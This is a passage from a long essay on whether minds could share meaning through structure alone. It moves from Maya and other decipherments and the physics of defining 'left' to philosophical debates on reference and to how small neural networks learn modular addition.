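On an earlier page, Förstemann found four large numbers that followed no obvious rule and reminded him of sums jotted on a slip of paper. In the 1920s John Teeple, a chemical engineer, recognised them as corrections. One is 68,900, or 265 × 260, so it also leads back to 1 Ahau. It is within three days of 118 true Venus periods, whereas 118 periods of 584 days total 68,912. Scholars disagree about how the Maya applied these corrections. But the numbers make sense if the table is about Venus, and Förstemann had identified the planet before anyone could explain them.

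### The eclipse table and two planets too many

Another eight pages of the codex contain a series of 69 columns covering 11,960 days. Guthe (1921), in *A Possible Solution of the Number Series on Pages 51 to 58*, explains that each column has a running total, three consecutive days and an interval, which is nearly always 177 or 148 days. These intervals are close to the lengths of six lunar months (177.18 days) and five (147.65 days). The whole series matches 405 lunar months (11,959.89 days). Guthe points out that this interpretation does not depend on the hieroglyphs or the pictures.

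Readers can also use the three kinds of entry to correct the scribe's mistakes. The first running total is 157, but the interval below it is 177. The dates show that 177 is correct, because the count moves from 11 Manik to 6 Kan, which takes 177 days. After 157 days it would have reached 12 Kan.

Förstemann saw that the series followed the Moon, but he thought it followed several planets as well. He noticed that 11,960 is 104 × 115, and took the 115 days to be the cycle of Mercury. He also matched six intervals to multiples of 398 days, his figure for Jupiter. One of them, 11,958, is 18 more than 30 × 398, and he accounted for the remainder with a sign that he read as "20". The six matches are not independent, because the series repeats its pattern every 3,986 days. Since 3,986 and 2,776 happen to be near multiples of 398, the other four intervals are too. Matches like these are easy to find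 with several planets to choose from and some tolerance for error.

Scholars now regard the series as a table for predicting solar eclipses. These can happen only at a new moon, and the possible dates are usually six months apart. Justeson and Lowry (2025), in *The design and reconstructible history of the Mayan eclipse table*, argue that the table grew out of an ordinary lunar calendar. Its length of 46 × 260 days fits the Moon about fifteen times better than it fits the cycle of eclipses. On their account, calendar specialists kept the predictions accurate by starting each new table before the old one ended, usually at month 358 and sometimes at month 223. With this method, they could have anticipated every solar eclipse observable in Maya territory for some 700 years. More than a century after first reading the numbers correctly, scholars were still revising their view of how the Maya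 used them.

### From dates to words

Förstemann's work soon allowed scholars to read most of the dates on the monuments. Many then lost interest in everything else, and some did not even draw the signs between the dates. Sylvanus Morley guessed correctly in 1915 that the monuments recorded the deeds of the people they portrayed, but by 1946 he had decided that they were about time and astronomy. In 1950 Eric Thompson, the most influential Maya scholar of his day, maintained that the signs other than numbers and dates stood for mystical ideas, not speech. The figures on a carved stone at Copan are the city's 16 rulers, but some scholars took them for an astronomy congress.

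Scholars at first failed to spell out Maya words with Landa's alphabet because they treated its signs as letters, and the Maya had no alphabet. When Landa asked how to write a Spanish letter, his informants seem to have drawn a sign for a syllable that sounded like the letter's name.

In 1952 Yuri Knorozov, a Russian scholar, read the signs as syllables instead. He used the pictures in the books to guess what the signs meant, and looked for matching words in Yucatec Maya, which was still spoken. In one book, two signs appear above a picture of a turkey, and the first is Landa's *cu*. The Yucatec word for turkey is *cutz*, so if scribes dropped the vowel of the last syllable, the second sign would be *tzu*. That second sign also appears above pictures of dogs, followed by a sign that Landa gives for L. Knorozov read the pair as *tzu-lu*, and *tzul* is a Yucatec word for dog.

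Thompson attacked the method, but evidence from the dates overcame the resistance. In 1960 Tatiana Proskouriakoff, who had worked as an architectural draughtswoman on the excavations at Piedras Negras in Guatemala, noticed that the monuments there stood in groups, and that the dates in each group fitted into one human lifetime. She proposed that each group recorded a single ruler. The earliest contemporary date in a group came with a sign that she nicknamed the "toothache" glyph, often beside a carving of a ruler taking the throne, so she concluded that the glyph meant accession. She later recognised the signs for birth and capture, again without needing to know how they sounded.

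Once scholars knew which signs were rulers' names, they could test Knorozov's method on those names. Scribes wrote the name of Pacal, a seventh-century ruler of Palenque, either with a picture of a shield (*pacal* in Maya) or with three signs that read *pa-ca-la*. Specialists can now read most Maya texts.

The table separates what the decipherers actually used from what they could have done without.

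| Step | What the scholars used | Could numbers and the sky have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| A dot is one and a bar five | The numerals | Yes |
| Place values and zero | The numerals and Landa's lists | Yes, from the sums in the Venus table |
| The order of the 20 days | Landa's list | Yes, from the eclipse table, except for where the list begins |
| The names of the days and months | Landa's list | No |
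| The signs for accession and birth | Dates, portraits and knowledge of human lives | No |
| The sounds of the signs | Landa's "alphabet", pictures and living Mayan languages | No |

The eclipse table would be enough to work out the order of the days because each column lists three days in a row. Across the 69 columns, each of the 20 signs appears with the one that follows it. Linking these pairs produces a circle with no first member. Förstemann believed that the codex began its list of days with Kan, whereas modern scholars usually begin with Imix, and the arithmetic works equally well with either.

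### Linear A, knotted cords and rongorongo

Linear A is a script from Bronze Age Crete that survives mainly in administrative records. Scholars can read its whole numbers, which are decimal, and recognise some of the goods. They also assign approximate sounds to many signs, using values from Linear B, a similar later script that Michael Ventris deciphered as Greek in 1952. But nobody has identified the language of Linear A.

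Arithmetic has nevertheless revealed the meaning of one word. A tablet from Hagia Triada lists six words with a 1 after each, then the word KU-RO and a 6. KU-RO introduces sums on other tablets too, so it must mean something like "total".

The same method can give values for the signs that stand for fractions. If a clerk adds 3J to 4J and writes 8, J must be a half. Montecchi (2010), in *Le frazioni, gli errori di calcolo e le unità di misura*, proposes 1/2 for J, 1/3 for D, 1/4 for E, 1/5 for B and 1/8 for F. Because the evidence is thin, Corazza, Ferrara and colleagues (2021), in *The mathematical values of fraction signs in the Linear A script*, looked for further support in the shapes of the signs, in statistics and in comparisons with other number systems, and found that these approaches largely agreed. Linear B scribes seem to have reused the sign for 1/10 as a measure of dry goods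 equal to a tenth of a larger unit.

The Inca kept records on khipus, sets of knotted cords that hang from a main cord. In 1912 Leland Locke showed that the knots record decimal numbers. The cluster of knots nearest the free end of a cord gives the units, the next cluster the tens, and the next the hundreds. A gap means zero. On some khipus, one cord carries the sum of the numbers on a group of others, which confirms the reading. Locke also had a hint from the colonial writer Garcilaso de la Vega, who had described the decimal places.

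Scholars can therefore read the numbers on most khipus, but seldom know what was counted. Some khipus do not follow Locke's pattern, and nobody can read them. In 2018 Manuel Medrano and Gary Urton linked six khipus from the Santa Valley in Peru to a Spanish census of 1670. The census lists 132 taxpayers, and the khipus have almost the same number of cord groups. This match gave them a clue to what some of the colours and knots might represent, but the clue came from having part of the same record in Spanish.

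Rongorongo, the script of Easter Island, survives on about two dozen wooden objects. In the 1950s Thomas Barthel recognised a lunar calendar on one of them, the Mamari tablet. A series of crescents, with a sign for the full moon among them, corresponds to the nights of a month. It is the only passage whose subject scholars generally agree on, and nobody can read the words in it. The islanders still speak their language, and visitors long ago wrote down the traditional names of the nights. Maya scholars had similar help, but rongorongo has far fewer texts and no equivalent of Landa's alphabet.

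### Science as a Rosetta Stone

Finney and Bentley use the Maya case in the NASA volume to challenge a more optimistic comparison. SETI researchers liked to point out that medieval Europe had learned from the ancient Greeks even though it could not reply to them. But Europeans had help from Byzantine, Arab and Jewish scholars who knew the texts and the languages. Finney and Bentley call all these people close cultural cousins, and think the Maya are a better model for a civilisation with which we have no such link.

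They argue that early success with Maya numbers and the calendar seems to have delayed the reading of the other signs, because it encouraged scholars to think that these also expressed ideas directly. The same belief had misled readers of Egyptian hieroglyphs since antiquity. In both cases, progress came when someone treated the signs as a record of speech and knew a descendant of the language, an advantage no one will have with an alien text.

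The history supports half of this argument. Numbers and astronomy did not supply the sounds of the Maya signs, and they have not done so for Linear A or rongorongo. It is harder to show that numbers and astronomy delayed the Maya decipherment. Finney and Bentley acknowledge that Thompson's authority and scholars' ignorance of Mayan languages also caused delay, and a pattern of dates led Proskouriakoff to recognize the kings in the inscriptions. To interpret that pattern, though, she had to know roughly how long people live and that kings come to power and die, and we would not know such things about an alien.

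The best reply is that Maya scribes wrote for people who already spoke the language and knew the calendar, so they could leave out the first day of the Venus count. A sender who wanted strangers to understand could teach them its language from scratch, as Freudenthal proposed. Finney and Bentley acknowledge this proposal but doubt that it would get beyond mathematics and physics.

The reply is persuasive for arithmetic, where the tests on human readers support it. It is weaker for bodies and social life, because even a willing teacher may have no shared example to start from. It does not apply to material that nobody designed for an outside reader, such as an intercepted broadcast between aliens or the representations inside a neural network.

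## Telling a distant listener which side is left

We could share all of physics with the recipients of a message and still struggle to explain the word "left" to them. Suppose they have built a model of a human body from our instructions and ask on which side to put the heart. We answer "the left", and they ask what "left" means. The science writer Martin Gardner called this the Ozma problem, after Project Ozma, Frank Drake's 1960 search for alien radio signals.

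In a preface that *Martin Gardner and Physics* reproduces, Gardner recalls asking in a 1952 paper whether a basic law of nature might one day prove to treat left and right differently. He ruled it out as unthinkable, but physicists found such a law about five years later.

### Why descriptions fail

The problem is hard only if there is no object that both sides can examine. Readers of Scientific American's *Galactic Challenge Part III* suggested pointing to an arrangement of galaxies that both sides can see, or using the radio waves that pass between them. A sender can make a wave's electric field turn like a corkscrew as it travels, which gives the listener a sample of one handedness, much as Freudenthal's dash was a sample of a duration. Gardner's problem excludes such samples, so the sender can only describe which side is left.

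Most descriptions are useless. The sender could mention an ordinary screw, but factories in the other galaxy may cut the thread the other way. DNA on Earth normally twists like a right-handed screw, as Scientific American's *A Galactic Challenge* explains, but life elsewhere may have started with mirror-image molecules. Magnets don't help either. A coil that carries a current has a north pole and a south pole, but Feynman (1957) points out that we use a right-hand rule to decide which is north. Alice, behind the looking glass, would reverse the rule and call that pole south. She would then use her reversed rule again to work out how the magnet pushes a wire, and the two reversals would cancel, giving her the correct answer.

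If every fact in the message would also hold in a mirror image of the world, a listener who takes "left" to mean right and "clockwise" to mean anticlockwise will find every sentence true. Adding more facts of the same kind will not correct the mistake, just as more sums would not help a reader who had swapped "equals" with "is different from" and "true" with "false".

### Wu's experiment with cobalt

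Until the mid-1950s, physicists believed that all the laws of nature were symmetric under reflection, a principle called parity conservation. Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang then noticed that nobody had tested it for the weak interaction, the force responsible for some kinds of radioactive decay. They proposed several experiments, and Chien-Shiung Wu of Columbia University carried out one of them with a team at the National Bureau of Standards. *Experimental Test of Parity Conservation in Beta Decay* (Wu, Ambler and colleagues, 1957) reported the result.

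They used cobalt-60, whose nuclei emit electrons as they turn into nickel. Each nucleus spins and acts as a tiny magnet. At ordinary temperatures the nuclei point in all directions, which would hide any preferred direction for the electrons. To line up the nuclei, the team put a crystal containing cobalt-60 in a magnetic field and cooled it to about 0.003 degrees above absolute zero, according to *Reversal of the Parity Conservation Law in Nuclear Physics*. They found that more electrons came out in one direction along the field than in the other.

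We can see why this breaks the symmetry by comparing cobalt nuclei with their reflection in an upright mirror, as Forman (1982) does in *Parity*. Nuclei that spin anticlockwise when seen from above send most of their electrons downwards. Their mirror images spin clockwise but still send most of their electrons downwards. If nature were symmetric under reflection, real nuclei that spin clockwise would do the same. But if we turn one of the original nuclei upside down, it spins clockwise and sends most of its electrons upwards, unlike the nuclei in the mirror.

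The sender can now use this experiment as a shared reference. Anyone with cobalt and the equipment to cool it to near absolute zero can produce the same lopsided decay and use it to find out which way is clockwise.

### Antimatter and the neutral kaon

Feynman saw that the cobalt instructions could still fail if the listeners were made of antimatter. Every kind of particle has an antiparticle with the opposite charge, and the electron's is the positron. A whole planet could in principle be made of antimatter, with positrons in its atoms where ours have electrons. The evidence in 1957 suggested that antimatter behaves like the mirror image of matter. If so, antimatter listeners would follow the instructions perfectly and put the heart on the wrong side. At the time, there seemed to be no way to warn them.

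Physicists call the combined swap CP, with C for charge and P for parity. As long as nature is symmetric under CP, a sender can define left only by first saying which charge is negative, and can't say that without relying on a definition of left. *'Per Aspera Ad Astra'*, an essay on the subject, compares this to the correct but useless definition "the thumb is left on your right hand".

In 1964 James Christenson, James Cronin, Val Fitch and René Turlay discovered that the decay of neutral kaons slightly violates this symmetry too, as *How Is Nature Asymmetric* describes. Neutral kaons are unstable particles that appear in high-energy collisions, and some live much longer than others. The four physicists found that the long-lived kind occasionally decays into two particles called pions, which CP symmetry forbids.

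That decay looks the same in a laboratory made of antimatter, so the listeners could not use it to learn whether they are made of matter or antimatter, but they could use a different decay of the same particle. Long-lived kaons often decay into a pion, a neutrino and either an electron or a positron, and positrons are slightly more common. Laboratories made of either matter or antimatter can produce long-lived kaons and will find the same excess of positrons. The listeners only have to check whether the more common particle is the kind in their own atoms.

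### The instruction

The following message assumes that the listeners already know the words for atoms, particles and charge, which the Cosmic Call tried to teach.

1. Make neutral kaons, which have about 974 times the mass of an electron, and wait until only the long-lived ones remain.
2. Some of them decay into a pion, a neutrino and a light particle with the mass of an electron. These light particles come in two kinds, with opposite charges. Count both kinds, and call the commoner one a positron.
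3. Look at the light particles in your own atoms. If they are positrons, you are made of antimatter. If they are the other kind, you are made of matter, as we are.
4. Place cobalt-60 inside a coil of wire, cool it to a few thousandths of a degree above absolute zero, and send a strong current through the coil.
5. Find the end of the coil towards which the cobalt emits more light particles. The direction from the middle of the coil to that end is "up". The direction from the middle to any point on the wire is "forward".
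6. At that point, the light particles flowing in the wire are moving left if you are made of matter, and right if you are made of antimatter.

The last two steps adapt a rule in *Fermi and the Theory of Weak Interactions* (2014) and do not require the listeners to have a head or a face. The excess of positrons in the kaon count is less than one per cent, so the listeners need several hundred thousand decays to distinguish it clearly from chance.

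As far as physicists know, one symmetry remains exact. The laws of physics would stay the same if someone reflected the world in a mirror, exchanged matter with antimatter and reversed the direction of time. This symmetry need not confuse the listeners, because they know, as we do, that a kaon exists before the particles it decays into.

### Numbers with and without a double

Mathematics also has structures with and without symmetries. Take the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, with the relation "comes next after". Suppose a rearrangement f of the numbers preserves this relation.

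- Only 0 comes next after nothing, so f(0) = 0.
- Since 1 comes next after 0, f(1) comes next after f(0), so f(1) = 1.
- In the same way f(2) = 2, f(3) = 3, and so on without end.

Nothing has moved. Mathematicians call such a structure rigid, and a recipient who knows the relation can identify each number from its place alone.

If we consider only addition, the whole numbers, including the negative ones, have a symmetry that exchanges each number with its negative. It turns 2 + 3 = 5 into (−2) + (−3) = −5, which is also true. Multiplication breaks this symmetry, because 2 × 3 = 6 would become (−2) × (−3) = −6, which is false. We can therefore use a single product to show a distant listener which numbers are positive, just as we used cobalt to show which side is left.

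The complex numbers have a symmetry that multiplication does not break. They consist of the ordinary real numbers together with a number i whose square is −1, and all the combinations a + bi. But the square of −i is also −1. Exchanging i and −i turns a + bi into a − bi, and sums clearly survive this. To check products, compare

(a + bi)(c + di) = (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i

(a − bi)(c − di) = (ac − bd) − (ad + bc)i.

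If we exchange i and −i throughout, every true equation stays true, so we can't tell them apart using only statements about real numbers, sums and products. Two civilisations could use opposite signs for i and still agree on every theorem. On paper, we draw 1 to the right of zero and i directly above zero, so multiplying by i is a quarter turn anticlockwise. To explain that convention, a sender would first have to solve the Ozma problem of telling a distant listener which side is left.

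Two copies of a structure match in exactly as many ways as the structure has symmetries, if we count the one that moves nothing.

| Structure | Possible matchings | What would leave only one |
|---|---|---|
| Natural numbers in order | 1 | Nothing more is needed |
| Positive and negative whole numbers, with addition | 2 | A product such as 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Complex numbers, with the real numbers held in place | 2 | A convention from outside mathematics |
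| The circle of 20 Maya day signs | 20 | The identity of any one day |
| Four things with no relations among them | 24 | The identities of three of them |

### Newman's objection to Russell

All these matchings assume that both sides know which relation they are talking about. The mathematician Max Newman showed how little a matching establishes without that knowledge. Bertrand Russell had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* that our perceptions reveal only the structure of the outside world, not the qualities of the things in it. Newman's *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) first defines two systems as having the same structure if their members can be paired so that related members of one always correspond to related members of the other. For example, a set of dots has the same structure as a group of people if lines join exactly those dots that stand for acquaintances.

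Suppose we know only that some relation gives the world a certain structure. Newman replied that we then know only how many things there are, because any collection with the right number of things has such a relation. For example, take a structure in which one thing is linked to each of three others, which are not linked to each other. We can find this structure in any four events by naming them a, α, β and γ. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" links a to each of the other three, and links none of those three to each other.

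Russell might have answered that only important relations count, but Newman saw no way to judge the importance of relations when we know only which things they link. On 24 April 1928 Russell wrote to Newman that he was "somewhat ashamed" not to have noticed the point himself. In the same letter, which Grattan-Guinness (2012) transcribes in *Logic, Topology and Physics*, he added that he had never really meant that we know nothing but structure. He had always assumed that the physical world was continuous in space and time with what we perceive.

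Newman's objection is decisive against the claim that some unspecified relation exists, but it has much less force when the relation is definite. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, argues that when the relations are definite, knowledge of structure is far from trivial and leaves open only which things stand in those relations. The distances between points in a neural network's map are a definite relation because researchers can measure them. If two such maps match, we learn more than how many points they have.

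### Putnam's permutations

Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher, extended the problem to language in the 1970s and 1980s. His permutation argument uses much the same method as Quine's rival dictionaries, and it works even on the rigid natural numbers. Suppose a reader takes "0" to mean one and "1" to mean zero, and takes "comes next after" to follow the order 1, 0, 2, 3, 4 and so on. Every true sentence about which number comes next is still true, and she can reinterpret the signs for addition and multiplication to fit. Rigidity determines which number is which once the relation is fixed, but Putnam allows the meaning of the relation to change as well.

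Putnam concluded that a theory that passed every possible test could not be false, because some interpretation of its words would always make it true. The argument needs only a consistent theory and a world with enough things in it. David Lewis found the conclusion incredible and looked for the mistake. He notes in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that Newman had anticipated the argument.

On a causal account of meaning, "cat" means cats because cats cause us to use the word. Putnam called this just more theory, since a determined reader can reinterpret "cause" too. Lewis replied that the account requires cats to actually cause our use of the word, and that Putnam had confused this with requiring the sentence "cats cause our use of the word" to come out true on some reading.

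Permutations therefore show that the truth of our sentences does not by itself determine what our words refer to, but they leave open whether something else could.

### Lewis's natural properties

Lewis preferred a different constraint, which he took from G. H. Merrill. On this view, groupings that follow real similarities in nature are better candidates for what words mean. Lewis's example of a bad candidate is the object composed of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. We can refer to this object, but no one should interpret a stranger's words as referring to it without a good reason.

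He makes this a matter of degree. The best candidates are the fundamental properties that physics discovers, such as mass and charge. The longer the chain of definitions needed to get from these to another property, the worse a candidate that property is. The correct interpretation best balances using good candidates against making what people say true. "Cat" does not mean electrons, although electrons are the better candidate, because almost everything we say about cats would then be false. The reader who counts 1, 0, 2, 3 does worse on this test because she needs an extra clause to explain swapping 0 and 1.

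Lewis's reply assumes that some similarities in nature are objectively greater than others, regardless of anyone's interests. Putnam called this "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Tim Button and Jared Warren raise a more practical difficulty, discussed in *access to reference magnets bitter pill* (2017), about how creatures like us could have come to recognise such divisions even if nature has them. The test of short definitions may also fail to rule out a rival that doesn't scramble the ordinary interpretation, such as one on which all our words refer to numbers. Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *Against Magnetism* (2013) that Lewis never held this theory of meaning, and that Lewis's actual account of language gives good reasons against it.

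Even so, something like Lewis's idea is hard to avoid. Yudell (2010), in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism*, examines attempts to defend a view like Russell's against Newman without restricting which properties count, and concludes that natural properties may be indispensable. Message designers also rely on the idea when they expect a recipient to prefer addition to a more complicated operation.

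The idea helps only when one candidate meaning is more natural than another. Lewis concedes in a footnote that rabbit stages and attached rabbit parts seem only a little less natural than rabbits, if at all, so his constraint gives Quine's linguist little help. It can't decide between i and −i, which are equally natural. The constraint also concerns what words mean, not how a decipherer could find out. Even if nature has divisions, she can rely on them only if she and the writer have found the same ones.

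Matching two minds by structure alone therefore requires a relation that can be identified in both, and a structure asymmetric enough that only one matching fits. The right matching also has to fit better than the next best by more than the errors in the data. A listener who is unsure about the kaons can count more decays. But if two networks represent the world slightly differently, more precise measurements will not remove the difference, which may hide the small asymmetries that single out the right matching.

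## Whether machines left to learn arrive at our arithmetic and our gravity

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, argued that aliens who want to talk to us will be able to, because they will think much as we do. Their bodies and history may differ from ours, but every mind that solves problems has limited time, space and materials. Minsky saw these shared limits as a reason to expect that an alien mind would find the same divisions in nature as we do.

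His first principle, which he called economics, is that any intelligence has to manage its resources, so it needs symbols for objects, causes and goals. For example, a scene with 50 features contains about a quadrillion sets of features. A mind that didn't group features into objects would hardly ever meet the same set twice, so it could learn nothing from experience.

The other principle is sparseness. Minsky thought that a few ideas, arithmetic among them, are far simpler than anything else that could do the same job, so any mind that starts with simple ideas and works upwards will find them first. He also thought that if two simple processes give similar results, they will usually be the same process.

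### The counting machines

Minsky had some evidence for sparseness. A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a fixed list of rules. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow began to work through all the possible lists and looked at what the first few thousand machines did. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most were soon repeating the same steps in a loop. Only a few did anything interesting, and all of those counted, by making a string of symbols one longer each time, without end. Minsky concluded that any machine that counts in a different way must be so complicated that a mind would find many ordinary counting machines first.

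Minsky also tried to change arithmetic slightly while keeping it useful. Suppose we leave out the number 4 and say that 2 + 2 is 5. Then 5, 7 and 9 become even numbers, and we still have to decide what 5 + 5 is. By the time every sum works again, we have only renamed the numbers, like Putnam's reader who counts 1, 0, 2, 3. Or suppose that 139 and 145 are the same number. Then 6 is the same as 0, so 4 + 5 is 3, and a sum can be smaller than either of the numbers added. Mathematicians have uses for such a system, but nobody could use it to keep track of goats. The natural numbers are rigid, and Minsky's examples suggest that there is also no similar system that an alien might confuse with them.

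The sparseness principle also gives Minsky an answer to Quine. Perhaps two people could mean different things by "green" and never notice, but one of the meanings would probably be far more complicated than the other, and both people would have learned the simple one. Minsky expected sparseness to support Freudenthal's Lincos too, including the scenes about social life.

Minsky called his own arguments "very weak". They may apply only to the early stages of mental evolution, when creatures still worry about survival, communication and control over their surroundings. We might not understand what more advanced aliens care about. He also accepted that sparseness must fail at some point, since complicated ideas can vary in all kinds of ways. And he accepted that people are bad judges of what is simple. Standing on two feet, for example, feels easy but depends on a great deal of hidden machinery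 in the brain.

Minsky drew broader conclusions from his experiment with Bobrow than it supports. The machines added one, which is much simpler than multiplying or finding prime numbers. Minsky and Bobrow decided which machines were interesting. The order of their search also depended on one particular way of writing programs, so a mind made of different parts might find different things easy.

### True everywhere, used everywhere

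Boudewijn de Bruin, in *Wittgenstein's Philosophy of Mathematics and the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, calls Minsky's essay a staunch defence of the view he is attacking. He grants that mathematics is true everywhere, in the sense that no observation could make us call a mathematical statement false, but it can be true in places where nobody uses it. He draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who thought that mathematics grows out of human activities such as sharing out nuts, and who imagined people who price timber by the area a pile covers, regardless of its height. De Bruin argues that if life elsewhere is different enough, our mathematics may never have arisen there.

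De Bruin admits that such societies are hard to imagine in detail. The timber sellers presumably count their money, so their numbers may well be the same as ours even though they disagree with us about what to measure.

His other objection is that a key at the start of a message cannot explain the rest unless the recipient knows it is a key. The recipient would need another key to find that out, and so on. Human readers do escape this regress. Reddick, for example, found the brackets in Busch's message although no one had told her to look for them, but she may have relied on habits that only humans share.

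In *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000), the linguist George Lakoff and the psychologist Rafael Núñez argue that the only mathematics we can know is the kind that human brains and bodies make possible. On their account, people are born able to tell at a glance whether they are seeing one, two or three objects, and they build the rest of arithmetic from everyday experience by metaphor. They understand adding, for example, as pushing two piles together or taking more steps along a path.

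This is a good account of how people come to understand numbers, but a weaker argument that aliens would lack them. An alien that gathers food or travels also deals with piles and steps, which lead to the same arithmetic. The gas creatures in the atmosphere of a planet like Jupiter are a harder case, because they may never have met anything that stays in a pile.

### Bees that add one

Honeybees offer a partial test. Their last common ancestor with us lived roughly 600 million years ago, and a bee's brain has about a million neurons, compared with about 86 billion in ours.

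Howard and colleagues (2018), in *Numerical ordering of zero in honey bees*, rewarded bees for flying to whichever of two cards had fewer shapes. When they then offered a blank card, the bees chose it more often than chance, as if zero were less than one. The following year the group trained bees in a small maze. Each bee saw a few shapes at the entrance. If the shapes were blue, the sugar was behind the card with one more shape than at the entrance, and if yellow, behind the card with one fewer. After 100 trials the bees chose correctly in roughly 60 to 75 per cent of tests.

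Bees can pass some tests of this kind without using numbers. A card with more shapes usually has more edges and a busier pattern, and MaBouDi and colleagues found that their bees had learned to go by such cues (*Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks*, 2021). Even if Howard's bees did use numbers, they only added one to very small numbers or subtracted one from them, in a task that people had designed. They also evolved on our planet, among flowers that can be counted. The experiments make it more plausible that very different brains find small numbers useful, but they are no evidence that those brains would go on to discover the primes.

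### How a small network adds

Neural networks are stranger than bees in some ways, and researchers can read every number inside them. Many researchers have studied networks that do clock arithmetic, which mathematicians call addition modulo 12. In it, 10 + 3 = 1 because the numbers start again after 12. Minsky got addition modulo 6 when he made 139 and 145 the same, because they differ by 6.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add modulo 113. They gave it the numbers as 113 unrelated symbols, so that it had no hint that 5 comes after 4. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. At first the network memorised these and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, it began to get the others right as well. The researchers then worked out what it was doing:

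1. The network places each number on several dials, each with 113 positions. On dial 14, every step from one number to the next moves the hand 14 positions. The network in question used dials 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. On each dial, it adds the turn for the first number to the turn for the second.
3. For each possible answer, it turns the hand back by that answer. If the answer is right, the hand returns to the top. The score is the cosine of the angle that remains, which is 1 at the top and −1 at the bottom.
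4. It adds up the scores from all the dials and picks the answer with the highest total.

For 60 + 70, the ordinary sum is 130, which is 17 more than 113, so the network should answer 17. On dial 14, the number 60 moves the hand 840 positions, or seven full turns and 49 positions. The number 70 moves it 980 positions, or eight full turns and 76 positions. Together, 49 and 76 make 125, which is one full turn and 12 positions. The number 17 moves the hand 238 positions, or two full turns and 12 positions, so the hand ends up in the same place.

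The network has no hands to turn, so it stores each angle as a cosine and a sine. To add the angles, it uses a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

Position 49 is at an angle of 156.1° and position 76 is at 242.1°. The rule gives (−0.914)(−0.468) − (0.405)(−0.884) = 0.786, which is the cosine of 38.2°, the angle of position 12. A similar rule gives the sine.

One dial is not enough to determine the answer. 25 is 8 more than 17, and 8 steps of 14 positions make 112, one position short of a full turn. So 25 scores almost as well as 17 on dial 14, but the other dials distinguish the two.

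| Possible answer | Dial 14 | Dial 35 | Dial 41 | Dial 42 | Dial 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

No wrong answer does better than 33, apart from 1, which scores the same. (The totals count every dial equally, whereas the real network gives some dials more weight.)

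Nanda and colleagues checked their account by removing parts of the calculation. Without the five dials, the network did no better than chance. When they instead removed everything that belonged to other dials, it did slightly better than with nothing removed.

The network learned to produce the same sums we do and to represent numbers on a circle, which is also how people picture clock arithmetic. But it adds using cosines, which children aren't taught to do. If an alien added this way and sent us only its answers, we couldn't tell how it had calculated them.

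### The Clock, the Pizza and the choice of dials

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported that networks of slightly different design use another procedure. They call the procedure above the Clock and this one the Pizza. In the Pizza, the network finds the point halfway between the two numbers on the dial. On an ordinary clock face, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 10 + 6 all make 4, and their midpoints all lie on the line from 2 to 8 through the centre. The network can therefore work out the sum from the line the midpoint lies on.

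The Pizza fails for numbers on opposite sides of the dial. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The network compensates with several dials. One such network got 32.8 per cent of sums right with one dial, 91.4 per cent with three and all of them with six.

The procedure a network learned depended largely on its attention, the part that lets one input control how much weight another receives. The Clock requires multiplication, which attention makes easy. Networks with strong attention tended towards the Clock, and the others towards the Pizza. Only about a third of the one-layer networks passed a strict test for arranging their numbers in circles. Some of the others arranged them in lines or twisted loops, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

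In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute the division between Clock and Pizza. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong's group had published, and looked at all the neurons for one dial together instead of one by one. Both networks contained the same flat disc of midpoints. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two designs were almost impossible to tell apart. A different design, which keeps the two inputs separate for longer, produced a doughnut, but the disc is a flattened version of that doughnut.

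*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes all these networks more abstractly. Each dial narrows the answer to a group of numbers, and the network outputs the number common to all the groups. The Chinese Remainder Theorem works the same way. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. The groups in a network have blurred edges, so the method also works for a prime such as 113, which can't be split into smaller factors. McCracken and colleagues do not know why networks with trainable embeddings or more than one hidden layer use only a few dials, while simpler networks use nearly all of them.

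Whether two networks add in the same way depends on how detailed our description is. Their single neurons may differ even though both networks follow the same "narrow it down and compare" method.

They also differ in which dials they use, and symmetry explains why. If every number is multiplied by 14, modulo 113, every correct sum stays correct. Addition modulo 113 has 112 symmetries of this kind, and they turn any dial into any other. No dial therefore suits the sums better than another, and which ones a network uses depends on chance. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove this for a simplified network in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*. Each neuron in that network ends up with a single dial, the one that happened to be strongest when training began, and every dial is equally likely.

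Two dials whose numbers add up to 113, such as 14 and 99, are mirror images, so there are only 56 distinct dials. There are 3,819,816 ways to choose five of them, so two networks will rarely make the same choice. This hardly hinders a translator, because anyone who understands dial 14 in one network will recognise dial 35 in another.

### Shuffling five cards

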